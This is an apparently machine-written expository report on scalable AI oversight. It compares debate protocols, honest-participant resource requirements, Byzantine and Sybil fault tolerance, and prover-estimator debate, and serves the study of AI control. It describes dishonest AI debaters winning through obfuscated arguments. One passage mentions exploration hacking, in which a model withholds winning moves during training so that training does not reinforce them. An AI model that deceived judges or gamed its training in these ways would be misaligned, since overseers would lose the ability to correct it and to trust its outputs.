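# How much compute, capital or voting power honest participants need in AI oversight schemes

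## Compute, capital and votes as assumptions about honest participants

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. For example, a company training a language model to draft legal contracts has to tell the model which drafts are good. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, yet nobody can afford to have experts read an entire contract for every training example.

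Some proposals set several AI systems against one another and leave the decision to a weaker party that people trust. The best known is debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, each trying only to win, and a human then picks the winner. The paper compares this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is any good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play against the first until the game ends, and the novice can then count the score.

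This works because the two players are equally strong. If the second copy gets a hundredth of the first one's computing time, a poor opening move may well win, and the novice will reach a false conclusion despite counting correctly. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) write in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate can serve safety only if both systems have proper incentives and equal computational abilities, and one of them tells the truth. They think these assumptions may be unrealistic.

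The overseer can sometimes do without the rival AI. Chen and colleagues construct proofs in which a single untrusted AI convinces a checker, provided the computation is "robust", meaning that its result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgments feeding into it are wrong. Their least demanding protocol for this case requires on the order of 1/ε human judgments, so roughly a hundred when ε is one percent. This approach does not work when the result depends on every single judgment. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such single-AI method can cover all computations.

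Debate is only one way to use rivals in oversight. Prediction markets let traders bet on a claim, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Dispute games, which some blockchains use, let a participant challenge a result that another has posted. Logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, runs a market among computer programs. Consensus protocols and panels of AI judges count votes. All of these can fail if honest participants have too little of the resource the scheme depends on, such as compute, capital or votes.

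### Honest, strategic and faulty participants

An honest participant reports what it believes and follows the rules, but it may still be mistaken. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) instead defines honesty as giving correct answers, which suits its purpose of bounding an error rate. The first definition is more useful for counting participants, because ten systems with the same blind spot can agree on a falsehood without any of them lying.

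A strategic participant follows the rules, breaks them, lies or waits, depending on what serves its goal. A merely faulty participant has no such goal; it crashes or is misconfigured. The difference affects how many machines a service needs. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services* (Schneider, 1990) considers a service that runs on several identical computers. If failed computers simply stop, the service needs t + 1 machines to survive t failures, so ten machines can lose nine. If failed computers may output anything, it needs 2t + 1 machines and a majority vote, so ten can lose only four.

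Engineers call a participant "Byzantine" if it may do anything, whether because it is dishonest or because it is broken. In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) found this category too coarse for networks whose computers have different owners. They added altruistic participants, who follow the program even against their own interest, and rational ones, who depart from it only when that benefits them. Their backup system tolerates any number of rational participants but at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine ones in a group of n, which is three in a group of eleven. Rational participants who collude count as Byzantine, which matters a good deal for AI. If four of the eleven collude, the guarantee no longer holds, even if no machine is broken and no one intends harm.

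*The threshold adversary* (2019), a post on the distributed computing blog Decentralized Thoughts, contrasts two traditions. Distributed computing divides the parties into honest and corrupt and puts a limit on the corrupt ones. Game theory treats everyone as self-interested. Debate leans on the second tradition, since the overseer has no model already known to be honest. Training rewards wins, so if honest play wins, training should produce honest play. Irving and colleagues rest the whole proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. The "honest participant" in a debate theorem is therefore a strategy, and the theorem gives how much compute that strategy needs. A strategic system might still decline to use it. Buhl and colleagues worry about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids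 trying certain winning moves during training so that training will not reinforce them.

### What the judge can promise

The judge is the trusted but weaker party, human or machine, that decides the outcome. A good set of rules for the judge has completeness, meaning that an honest participant defending a true claim can win, and soundness, meaning that a participant defending a false claim can be beaten.

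Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this precisely for debate. Debater A argues for a claim, debater B argues against it, and c and s are two chosen numbers with c > ½ > s.

- Completeness c: if the claim is true, an honest A gets the judge to accept it with probability at least c, whatever B does.
- Soundness s: if the claim is false, an honest B keeps the probability of acceptance at or below s, whatever A does.

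"Whatever" includes strategies that use unlimited computing time. The gap between c and s can be small, because the overseer can repeat the debate and take the majority result. With c = ⅔, the majority result of 101 independent runs is wrong less than once in a thousand times.

Both guarantees assume an honest debater. Soundness in a debate depends on an honest opponent to catch false claims, whereas in a proof with a single AI the checker catches them, so no AI has to be honest. If both debaters are dishonest, or the honest one runs out of compute halfway through, neither guarantee applies.

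### Compute, capital, votes and false identities

Honest participants may need compute, capital or votes. Compute is the amount of calculation a participant can perform. Capital is the money or other stake it can trade with or put at risk. Votes are the identities that have a say in a decision. Debate depends mainly on compute, markets on capital, consensus and panels on votes, and dispute games on both compute and capital.

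Votes are the easiest of these to counterfeit, because one party can secretly run many accounts or participants, called Sybil identities. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which gave them their name, considers a network that has no central authority to vouch for newcomers and admits each identity only after it solves a computational puzzle. The paper shows that a party with g times the resources of the weakest acceptable member can present g identities, so a system that tolerates a fraction φ of dishonest identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of dishonest parties. If the network tests newcomers one after another instead of all at once, a single party can reuse the same computer for every test and create as many identities as it likes. Software that can copy itself can create identities with almost no effort, but compute remains scarce.

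Some systems tie influence directly to a scarce resource. Bitcoin's security depends on the assumption that honest participants control more processing power than any cooperating group of attackers. Under proof of stake, voting weight depends on how many coins each participant holds. *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) notes that computational puzzles use up a resource, while proof of stake only measures it. The paper also quotes the computer scientist Dahlia Malkhi's objection that proof of stake is "giving power to people who have lots of money".

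### Honest overhead and required share

Two measures make these schemes comparable. Honest overhead is the resources the honest side needs divided by the resources the dishonest side uses, so a value below 1 favours the honest side. Required share is the smallest fraction of votes, stake or wealth that honest participants must control for a guarantee to hold.

Computer security has a precedent for the first. Gupta and colleagues compare the attacker's spending rate T with the spending rate of all honest members together. For blockchains they conjecture that the honest rate can be as low as about √(TJ) + J, where J is the rate at which honest newcomers join. With J set to 1 and constant factors ignored, the honest side spends 11 when the attacker spends 100, an overhead of 0.11, and 101 when the attacker spends 10,000, an overhead of about 0.01. The overhead therefore falls as the attack grows,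 though with no attack the honest side still spends 1 and the ratio is useless. Not every protocol does so well. *Scalable and Secure Computation Among Strangers* (2019) presents a method for n computers to reach agreement using about (T + n) log n bits of messages when attackers send T bits. For attacks of between n and n² bits, that allows an overhead above 1 that grows with log n.

In debate, the compute an honest participant needs varies greatly with the rules. The 2018 proposal put no limit on the honest debater's compute. The protocols of Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the honest side's work polynomial in the size of the problem, even when the dishonest side's work is exponential. Buhl and colleagues would accept an AI that needs "only slightly more compute" to check an argument than another AI needs to make it, but their formal condition allows a polynomial factor more. That factor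 can be large. For example, n² is a million when n = 1,000.

When every vote takes the same amount of compute or money, a required honest share of r corresponds to an honest overhead of r/(1 − r), the ratio of honest to dishonest spending. Honest participants must therefore spend slightly more than dishonest ones to hold a majority, and twice as much to hold two-thirds of the votes.

### How many must be honest

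*Trust-efficient design*, a note from the blockchain project Arbitrum, defines a trust assumption as the assumption that some party or quorum is honest, for example that at least seven of a committee's ten members are. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, classifies such assumptions in *Trust Models* (2020, also on HackerNoon as *Do trust models deserve their title*) by how many participants must behave as expected, out of how many, what would motivate them to do so, and how badly the system fails if they do not. The first two criteria give a range from "1 of 1", where the system depends on a single party, through "N/2 of N", which requires an honest majority, to "1 of N", where any one honest participant is enough.

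For AI oversight four forms matter:

- One honest participant with sufficient means. Debate and dispute games belong here.
- An honest majority, as in a vote or in Bitcoin.
- An honest two-thirds, as in consensus among parties who can lie differently to different listeners.
- Any positive starting weight, given enough time. This is the form in logical induction, where successful traders grow richer and so gain influence.

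Suppose an honest trader starts with a thousandth of all the money in a market, and its wealth relative to everyone else's combined grows by ten percent a round. It will hold half the money after 73 rounds. If it starts with a millionth, it needs 145 rounds, and if it starts with nothing, it never reaches half. An overseer who needs an answer by round 20 would get little help from the trader in any of these cases.

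Buterin considers needing one honest participant out of N ("1 of N") much closer to needing no trust than to needing an honest majority, and wants N to be as large as possible. The reasoning holds when the participants are independent. If each has a one-in-ten chance of being honest, ten of them include at least one honest participant 65 percent of the time, and fifty do so more than 99 percent of the time. If the fifty are copies of one model and are either all honest or all dishonest, the chance of having an honest participant is still one in ten.

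Buterin's question about motive also applies to the "1 of N" cases. Somebody has to look for the error, and if errors are rare, looking takes effort and is seldom rewarded. Buterin also distinguishes a liveness failure, in which people temporarily cannot do something they want to do, from a safety failure, in which the thing the system exists to prevent happens. An oversight scheme that returns no answer has had a liveness failure, the milder of the two.

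### Ten participants

Take ten participants who must settle whether the result of a long calculation is right.

| Scheme | What the honest side needs | Dishonest participants it can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus without signatures | more than two-thirds of the votes | 3 |
| Majority vote with a trusted count | more than half of the votes | 4 |
| Dispute game | one participant who can afford to play | 9 |
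| Prediction market | enough of the money | no fixed number |

The figure for consensus comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 participants when messages carry no unforgeable signature. A traitor can tell one colleague "attack" and another "retreat", and the colleagues cannot work out afterwards who lied. Signatures remove that limit when the task is to relay one participant's message faithfully. A trusted counter who sees each vote once also prevents traitors from telling different participants different things, so the ordinary majority rule applies.

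The figure of nine in the dispute game's row holds only if the tenth participant notices the false result, has the compute to redo the calculation, and has the capital to stay in the dispute until the judge rules. If any of these conditions fails, the number drops to zero.

Suppose nine honest traders in the market have $100 each and one dishonest trader has $10,000. The honest traders are 90 percent of the participants but hold 8 percent of the money. If instead the trader with $10,000 is honest and the other nine are dishonest, the honest trader holds 92 percent of the money.

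False identities change the figures in the table again. Suppose nine honest participants hold one identity each, and a tenth, dishonest participant has enough compute to present several. Consensus needs at least 3f + 1 identities to tolerate f dishonest ones, so it still works if the dishonest participant has four identities out of thirteen, but fails if it has five out of fourteen. In a majority vote, the honest participants lose their majority once the dishonest one has nine identities. In a dispute game, no number of identities can outvote the honest player, but each can open a dispute that the honest player must spend resources answering. In a market, a dishonest trader gains no weight by splitting $10,000 among several accounts, because the total stays the same.

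## Debate with unlimited compute and arguments too costly to refute

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, both debaters may give the same answer, so the rules never force anyone to lie. In the paper's example of a disagreement, debater A proposes a holiday in Alaska and B proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. A objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and B replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement is a rebuttal of the one before it. If A switches from Alaska to Hawaii, A loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The judge hears a single line of argument and never learns about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. That line is good evidence only if both debaters have looked for better replies and found none.

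### Narrowing a dispute to one checkable point

The same game can settle questions with far too many parts to check one by one. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. A states the total and the number in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and B says which. A then splits that half in two, and so on. After a hundred rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from this test, the judge only has to check additions and subtractions.

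Irving and colleagues use this kind of narrowing to show how far debate can reach in principle. They replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Without debaters, H can answer only the questions it can work out itself. If one debater may supply evidence x, H can also settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", which make up the class NP. With an opponent who may reply y, the form becomes "is there an x such that H accepts whatever y is?" A longer debate adds more alternations:

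∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

Here q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A chooses the x's marked ∃ and B chooses the ones marked ∀, so A can force a win exactly when the formula is true. By a standard theorem, every problem in PSPACE has this form, with a polynomial number of alternations. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples are perfect play in any board game of limited length and the simulation of a physical system for an exponential number of steps.

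A single AI can also prove any PSPACE claim to a polynomial-time checker, by a 1992 theorem of Adi Shamir's. But Chen and colleagues point out that Shamir's result fails once the computation consults a black box, such as human judgement, whereas the debate result still holds because there is a second debater.

The theorem assumes optimal play, and Irving and colleagues give both debaters "arbitrary computational power" to achieve it. Honest debaters need that power more than liars do. The best method the 2018 paper cites for counting primes up to n bits takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is 10¹⁵ for n = 100 and 10³⁰ for n = 200. If A lies, it can make up its counts, but B has to know the true ones to tell which half is false. Going from 100 bits to 200 therefore adds a hundred rounds for the liar and the judge, but multiplies the honest debater's work by 10¹⁵. The honest debater's overhead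 has no upper limit in this version of debate. Irving and colleagues call these complexity results analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE.

"AI safety via debate" also reports a small experiment in which the debaters could come close to optimal play. The judge was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels with 59.4 percent accuracy. Two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits and took turns revealing three pixels each. With both debaters limited to 10,000 simulated continuations per move, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to name its digit in advance, but 74.4 percent if the liar won whenever the judge chose a wrong digit. A six-move game is short enough to search well, unlike an argument about a legal contract or a physics problem.

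### A lie that costs nothing to tell

Real debaters have limited compute, which a dishonest debater can exploit by producing in polynomial time an argument that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit this "obfuscated argument problem" to Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who described it in 2020. An obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate with a reasonable amount of compute, though both may know there is one.

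Take RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A quick test shows both debaters that it is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, but the test does not reveal them. The liar maintains that the number is prime. It picks some number X and makes two claims:

- RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and X.
- RSA-2048 has no factor between X and its square root.

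Together the claims imply that the number is prime, because every composite number has a factor no larger than its square root. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but to win it has to identify a false one. If it could do so for every X, it could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about a thousand answers. Reliably identifying a false claim is therefore as hard as factoring the number.

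If the honest debater guesses at each split, the chance that the disputed range still contains the factor after ten rounds is about one in a thousand. The liar will almost certainly win, because the judge will check a range with no factor in it.

Appealing to the primality test does not necessarily help. The honest debater can present the test with a proof that it works, but the liar can reply that the proof must contain a wrong step that it cannot identify. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's argument contains a flaw but cannot locate it. If the judge accepts such arguments, false ones get through and soundness fails, but if the judge rejects them, an honest debater with a long but correct argument loses and completeness fails.

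By the usual estimate, the number field sieve, the best published method for factoring large numbers of this kind, needs roughly 10³⁵ operations for a 2,048-bit number. Even if the liar used a million operations to choose X, the honest participant would need about 10²⁹ times as much compute as the liar.

### What the factoring results of 2026 change

*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) attributes the record to the coordination of computing capacity, not to a new algorithm. An honest debater with the same hardware could now win the debate about RSA-896. By the estimate used above, RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times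 as much work.

Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys in November, but that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Later that month a rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a way to factor in polynomial time, which would let the honest debater win with little compute. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of November 25. Six AI-generated papers from Google Research may have fed the rumour. According to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026), the papers prove, without relying on unproven assumptions, how long the number field sieve takes, but do not make it faster.

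On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that unreleased models had helped them find weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that the labs will not publish their methods. The announcement is not evidence of a fast factoring algorithm. A debater that relies on published methods still cannot factor RSA-2048, so the example remains valid.

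A fast algorithm would invalidate the example but not solve the problem, because the liar's trick also works in plain logic. To defend a false claim F, the liar picks a statement P that neither debater can settle and that seems about as likely to be true as false. It then asserts "P" and "if P, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the second if P is true and the first if P is false, so the honest debater must settle P to know which. The liar can defend both assertions in the same way with new statements. After 20 rounds the argument has about a million parts, of which one is false. A judge who checks a thousand of them at random has about a one in a thousand chance of finding it.

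In debates between people about physics problems, researchers found that arguments that take too much work to refute were possible for every question they studied. An experienced physicist may find an approach suspicious, but that intuition comes from years of solving problems and is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check.

### How a limited honest debater can beat an unlimited liar

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, stops a liar from choosing how the argument goes. Everyone first agrees on a procedure, either a program or a list of plain-language instructions, that would settle the question if carried out. The debaters then argue only about whether debater A followed it correctly.

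1. A writes down the result of every step.
2. B names one step that it considers wrong, together with the earlier results that this step uses.
3. The judge checks that step alone. If it is correct, A wins, and if not, B wins.

A small example shows why this works. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The agreed procedure builds up to 2⁹⁰ through smaller powers of 2. Each step squares the previous result, doubles it where necessary and keeps only the remainder after division by 91. The true final remainder is 64, so 91 is composite. If A is dishonest, it will try to show that the final remainder is 1.

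| Power of 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 22 | 45 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True remainder | 2 | 4 | 32 | 46 | 23 | 57 | 64 |
| A's version | 2 | 4 | 32 | 46 | 23 | 27 | 1 |

A chose its false entry well, since 27 squared does leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. But B runs the calculation, compares the two rows and points to the first difference. The judge works out 23 × 23 × 2 = 1,058, divides by 91, gets a remainder of 57 and rules against A.

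Unlimited compute would not have helped A, even if it searched through every possible false row. A row in which each entry follows from the one before must end in 64, so any row that ends in 1 contains a mistake. B can always find one by looking for the first place where A's row differs from the correct row, because everything before that point is correct. B doesn't need to know that 91 is 7 × 13. The same calculation for RSA-2048 has about two thousand entries, so an honest debater can, without factoring the number, refute the claim that it passes this test.

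For a procedure of T steps, the honest debater does on the order of T log T work, which is roughly the work of carrying out the procedure once, plus some bookkeeping. The number of human judgements the judge needs does not grow with T. The liar also has to fill in T entries. Ignoring constant factors, the honest debater therefore does at most about log T times as much work as the liar, or 20 times as much for a million steps, and this ratio falls if the liar does more.

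Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which A does not write out every step. A states only what the computer's memory would contain halfway through, B says which half contains the lie, and they repeat this on that half until one step is left. Lying then takes less work. If the procedure takes a million steps but uses only a thousand bits of memory, a liar only has to invent the memory's contents about twenty times, while the honest debater still has to run the procedure. The overhead, meaning the honest debater's work divided by the liar's, is then around 1,000. For a procedure of T steps, the honest debater's total work stays on the order of T log T, whatever the liar does.

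### When the steps depend on human judgement

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to uncertain judgements. In their example, the debaters review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and A leaves out a study because of a flaw in its methods. A must state how likely a human rater is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75 percent. If B objects, the judge puts the question to human raters, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent. If B does not object, the debaters draw the answer at random, with a 75 percent chance of "yes", and each contributes a random number so that neither controls the draw.

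Small errors can add up over a long argument, so the theorem uses a number K to measure how sensitive the conclusion is to them. If no individual judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows as K²T log T and the number of human judgements as K². With a million steps, debate saves the judge effort only if K is well below 1,000.

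Even in the best case, K = 1, the "constant number" of human judgements needed to settle a single objection is about 20 million, using the constants in the proof. For a thousand-step argument, the honest debater has to simulate about 50 million answers at every step. Proofs often use far larger constants than a working system would need. The honest debater must also be able to predict human judgements accurately on any question, an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues say may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

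### The price of writing everything out

Doubly-efficient debate covers only arguments that a person could in principle check by reading them in full. The judge reads a tiny part of the argument, but the debaters must be able to produce all of it. In the 2018 version, by contrast, debaters could argue about exponentially long computations that nobody wrote down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a very powerful AI might reach correct conclusions for which no reasonably short, human-checkable argument exists. An honest debater defending such a conclusion would have nothing to submit. The researchers leave open whether some intermediate scheme could handle these cases efficiently, and prover-estimator debate is a later attempt at one.

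When A has to propose a solution and then defend it, the theorems' bound on the honest debater's work also excludes the compute needed to find the solution. Suppose the claim is that RSA-2048 has a factor below some X. The factor proves the claim and takes one division to check, but the bound does not include the 10³⁵ operations needed to find it.

How much work honesty takes depends on which procedure the parties agree to use. The remainder test takes little work, but if they agree to try every possible factor of RSA-2048, neither debater could ever finish writing the argument. Someone therefore has to find a procedure short enough to write out, and the protocol includes no method for finding one.

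### How little the judge has to read

The judge's share of the work can shrink much further. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the minimum number of bits of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right decision.

The method represents a computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates with two inputs each. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, this takes log₂ s + 3 bits, which is 33 bits for a billion gates and 43 for a trillion. The judge reads only ten more bits for the larger circuit, but one debater has to write, and the other has to check, a thousand times as many gate outputs.

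The method also works on the judge's own reasoning. The debaters hold a debate of the 2018 kind, then one of them writes out, gate by gate, how the judge's program would decide it, and the judge checks a single gate. This lets the judge settle any PSPACE problem by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. No method can do much better when the answer depends on every bit of the input. Across all possible debates, a judge that reads ℓ bits per debate can read fewer than 2^ℓ different positions, so it needs about log₂ n bits to be able to read any position in the input. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read saves at most about three bits.

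Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a judge needs around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however complex the problem is. Strictly, 20 is the minimum for an answer that depends on the whole input. If the judge's program needs n³ gates, where n is the input length, their method requires reading 63 bits. Both numbers are tiny compared with the million bits in the input.

The 2026 results again assume that both debaters have unlimited compute, so they don't reduce how much the honest one needs. To use the method on a hard PSPACE problem, the honest debater must first play the original debate perfectly, which may take exponential time. A liar with an obfuscated argument still has the advantage there, however few bits the judge reads. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the judge can still read so few bits when the debaters' compute is limited.

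## Debate protocols for honest debaters with limited compute

A debater that cannot find the flaw in an argument may still be able to estimate roughly how likely each part is to be wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a protocol in which such estimates are enough. One debater, the prover, answers the question and argues for its answer. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to the prover's claims. To score, the prover has to identify which probabilities are wrong and whether they are too high or too low. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem, and the bounds below come from the corrected version.

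### Probabilities in place of a located flaw

The prover splits a claim into q sub-claims, then splits one of those, and so on for d levels.

1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that "yes" is correct. The judge draws a random answer with that probability, and the prover earns a small opening reward if the draw matches its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
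3. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The judge draws "true" or "false" for each sub-claim from these probabilities and works out what the draws imply for the current claim. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
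5. The prover picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim. After the last split, the judge decides the remaining claim directly and compares the verdict with the estimator's probability.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses. The stakes rise from round to round, so the judge's own verdict at the end counts most.

Suppose a liar defends the claim that RSA-2048 is prime by claiming that neither of two ranges contains a factor. The estimator knows that the number is composite, so it gives "prime" a probability of zero. Without needing to factor the number, it then assigns a 50 percent chance to each claim being the false one, with exactly one of them false. This is consistent with its first answer, because every possible outcome includes a false claim, so the liar gains nothing from comparing the two answers. The liar must now pick a range and say whether 50 percent is too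 high or too low. If it doesn't know where the factor is, it can only guess, and its gains and losses cancel over many debates.

### How far an error can spread

The protocol works for true claims only if small errors in the sub-claims have limited effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if errors of at most e in the probabilities of the sub-claims lead to an error of at most ρe in the probability of the conclusion.

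Suppose 99 studies have tested a drug, and the drug counts as effective if most of them are sound and show a benefit. If 66 of them do, at least 17 of those 66, or about a quarter, would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. An estimator that completely denies the conclusion while keeping its probabilities consistent must therefore lower its probabilities for the supporting studies by about 25 percentage points on average. That makes ρ about 4 (66/17 ≈ 3.9).

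If only 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, the estimator can claim that exactly one of them is wrong without saying which. Its estimate for each study is then off by only two percentage points, yet it still denies the conclusion, so ρ is 50.

The 2025 version of the theorem required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank as they passed up to the main claim. The corrected version allows errors to grow, but its bounds contain ρ raised to a power that increases with the depth of the debate.

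### What an honest prover needs

Completeness requires the prover to have a ρ-stable split at every level and to be able to answer every sub-claim correctly. Such a prover can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any estimator, even one with unlimited compute. It does this by telling the truth throughout and always picking the sub-claim on which the estimator is furthest off.

The drug example shows why. With ρ = 4 and a single split, the stakes are 1/16 for the opening reward, 1/4 for the comparison and 1 for the judge's final verdict. The prover truthfully says that the drug works, and the estimator falsely gives this a probability of zero, which deprives the prover of the 1/16. The estimator now has two ways to go on:

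- It can give truthful probabilities for the studies. These imply that the drug works, which contradicts its earlier zero, and the prover gains 1/4.
- It can lower its probability for each supporting study to 75 percent, which keeps its answers consistent. The prover picks one of these studies, the judge confirms it, and the prover gains 1/4 in the last round.

The estimator also loses 1/4 by mixing the two, so it always loses more by lying than the 1/16 it saves. With only 50 supporting studies, this no longer holds. The estimator lowers each probability by two points, and the truthful prover gains 0.02 instead of the 1/16 it would have gained against an honest estimator.

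### What an honest estimator needs

Soundness does not require stability, and it holds even if the prover's argument is obfuscated. For every prover strategy there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin of error that shrinks as the estimator gets larger. A prover that lies on a tenth of the questions thus earns about a tenth less than one that never lies, provided η is small compared with 1/ρ^(d+1). The equilibrium theorem sets η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and concludes that the prover answers fewer than 5ε of the questions wrongly. For an error rate below five percent, ε has to be one percent.

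To prove that such an estimator exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with one that assigns equal probability to all 2^q combinations of true and false sub-claims. They then look for a test that uses the prover's strategy and can distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the true answers on average. If one exists, they adjust the probabilities in the direction the test indicates and look for another. The limit on the number of adjustments does not depend on how hard the sub-claims are. Once no such test remains, the prover cannot exploit the remaining errors.

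Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that this construction "cannot be run", because every adjustment uses the true answers, which take exponential compute to obtain. They have shown that a small estimator exists, but an overseer would have to hope that training finds it.

The estimator also needs access to the prover. Suppose the liar made the composite number itself by multiplying two primes. It would know where the factor is and bet correctly every time against an estimator that says 50 percent. The theorem therefore lets the estimator run the prover's strategy as part of its own calculation, so it can see which way the prover would bet. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) assumes that the two AIs have similar compute. When a reader asked what happens if only the prover knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the two debaters are supposed to have the same heuristics,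 as two copies of one model would. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, the guarantee does not hold. An overseer who trains both models can give the estimator a copy of the prover, but one who buys answers from another company usually cannot.

### How much compute is "comparable"?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the honest side's computational cost as "comparable" to the opponent's. Their proof gives the estimator a circuit of size

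O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²)

where n is the length of the question in bits and every gate may call the prover. If calls to the prover dominate the cost, this is an upper bound on the honest overhead, up to a constant factor.

The factor 2^(3q) comes from the number of adjustments, the 2^q combinations each adjustment has to cover, and the 2^q probabilities the estimator writes out. Multiplied by the q in front, it is 128 for two sub-claims, 1,536 for three and 163,840 for five. For the 99 drug studies it would be about 10⁹¹, so the theorem is useful only if each split produces few sub-claims.

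The equilibrium theorem sets η = ε/ρ^(d+1), which adds a factor of ρ^(2(d+1))/ε². The table combines the two factors for a five-level debate with ε = 1 percent in which all the sub-claims are true.

| Sub-claims per split (q) | The conclusion holds if | ρ | q · 2^(3q) | ρ¹²/ε² | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | both are true | 2 | 128 | 41 million | 5.2 billion |
| 3 | two are true | 1.5 | 1,536 | 1.3 million | 2.0 billion |
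| 5 | three are true | 1.67 | 163,840 | 4.6 million | 750 billion |

The product still has to be multiplied by nd², which is 25,000 for a question of 1,000 bits. These figures come from an upper bound with its constant factor set to one, and a good estimator may need far less. But the theorem guarantees only the bound, which is no use at this depth because a five-level argument with five sub-claims per split has only 3,125 claims at the bottom, and an overseer could check them all.

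The advantage appears only in deeper debates, and only if ρ is less than the square root of q, because the number of claims at the bottom grows as q^d and the bound grows roughly as ρ^(2d). For majority votes among five sub-claims, the bound falls below the number of claims at the bottom after about 64 levels, when there are more than 10⁴⁴ of them. With ρ = 4, each split needs at least 17 sub-claims, so q · 2^(3q) is at least about 4 × 10¹⁶. "Comparable" here means that the estimator's work is at most a polynomial factor larger than the prover's, so two equally large models may not be evenly matched.

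The number of debates needed for training is a separate requirement. If a debater attacks sub-claims at random, training needs about q^d debates before one exposes a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their protocol needs about ρ^d.

### Choosing what to check by its weight

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the estimator with a challenger that makes spot checks.

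1. The prover splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. Its answers must imply what it said about the current claim, or it loses.
2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the result exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise the challenger draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. This becomes the current claim.
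4. After d splits the judge decides the last claim, and the prover wins if it answered that claim correctly.

The calculation gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ. Call a set of sub-claims a sensitive block if the conclusion would change when the prover's answers to exactly those sub-claims were wrong. The challenger then solves a linear program:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, where no weight is negative and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

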